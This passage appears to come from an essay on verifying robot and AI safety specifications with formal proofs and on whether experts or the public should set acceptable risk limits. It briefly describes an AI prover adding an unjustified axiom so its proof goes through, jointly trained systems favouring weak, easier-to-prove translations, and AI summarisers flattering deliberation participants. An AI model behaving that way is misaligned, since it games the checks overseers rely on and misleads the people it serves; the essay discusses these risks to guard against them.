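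Human reviewers will do better if they don't start from the AI's draft. Before reading it, they can write down what should follow from the axioms, or describe past accidents, and then test the draft against what they wrote. A tool can also remove one axiom at a time and report which theorems lose their proofs, so that reviewers can concentrate on the axioms that matter most.

If one AI system drafts the axioms and also looks for the proofs, people lose a useful warning. When Mitsch and colleagues couldn't prove their robot safe without a limit on its reaction time, they learned from the failure what was missing. An AI whose proof fails can add the axiom it needs. The new axiom may be true, or it may be like the "assume" line in Kobeissi's example, which contradicted the code above it. People could prevent this by fixing the axioms before the search for a proof begins and reviewing every later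 addition separately.

A proof checker can't reject a false premise that the drafter and the prover share. Suppose an AI system omits an important hazard from 5% of its drafts, and a second system reviewing them misses 10% of those omissions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of drafts will still have the flaw. If half of the omissions come from a blind spot that both systems have, the figure is 2.75%. Two models trained on the same accident reports may well share blind spots.

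Training can make this worse. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training two AI systems together, one that translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and one that proves them. A translation counts as correct if the prover can prove it and it is as useful in later proofs as the original statement. This would filter out most false translations, because nobody can prove a false statement from true axioms. Weak translations are a bigger danger because they are easier to prove, as when "the robot stops within 1 metre" is translated as "the robot stops". The usefulness condition should catch this when a later theorem needs the distance, but a safety specification is often the last theorem, so no later proof depends on it.

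### Experts or the public

Experts have the stronger claim to decide questions of fact. A vote can't change how far a robot slides on a wet floor, and most people don't have time to learn how to measure it. Experts can also try to prove each other wrong, as cryptographers do in open competitions. And they can work quickly, which matters if a new AI model comes out every few months.

But the experts who certified the 737 MAX were wrong about how pilots would respond to several alarms at once, and the people most likely to know better were ordinary airline pilots who had been in that situation. Hospital porters may know more than a robotics engineer about who runs in a hospital corridor. This is a good reason to consult the people affected even about facts, as witnesses with relevant evidence.

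The best argument for public deliberation about risk and harm is that expertise can't settle how much of either is acceptable. An engineer can calculate that a faster robot will deliver medicine four minutes sooner and cause one more broken wrist a year, but engineering doesn't determine whether that is a good exchange. The people who might break their wrists have a better claim to decide than the company that sells the robot. A developer that sets its own limit also has a financial reason to set it too high.

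But deliberation has serious practical limits. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue before giving their views, usually involve 200 to 500 people, because larger groups are impractical to run. If 3% of the public use wheelchairs, a representative panel of 200 will have about six wheelchair users. The paper proposes using AI to summarise contributions so that larger groups can deliberate. Participants should be able to contest the summaries, and AI should never make the decision. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) expresses confidence that the technology is ready, but also calls for research into AI systems that flatter participants instead of challenging them.

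People may also still disagree after a long and fair discussion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls such disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but notes that people often accept the result of a vote they lost. People rarely accept an expert committee's choice of risk limit in the same way, especially if they never knew the committee existed.

Experts should estimate what each option would do, and the people affected should decide which results they will accept. This works only if the experts show their uncertainty. If Boeing had asked passengers how often they would tolerate a "major" failure, their answer would have been useless, because the rating was based on the assumption that pilots would react in time. Boeing would have needed to ask how often they would tolerate a failure that kills everyone on board if the pilots are slow to recognise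 it.

A panel's work ends when it votes, so someone else has to be responsible for each assumption while the system is in use. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had written the assumption about immediate action and Boeing had applied it, but neither was clearly responsible for testing it against several alarms. A hospital could avoid this by naming one person for each axiom about its robot, with the authority to stop the robot if the axiom turns out to be false. For example, the head of maintenance might be responsible for the floor's grip and would need to know when someone was about to mop it.
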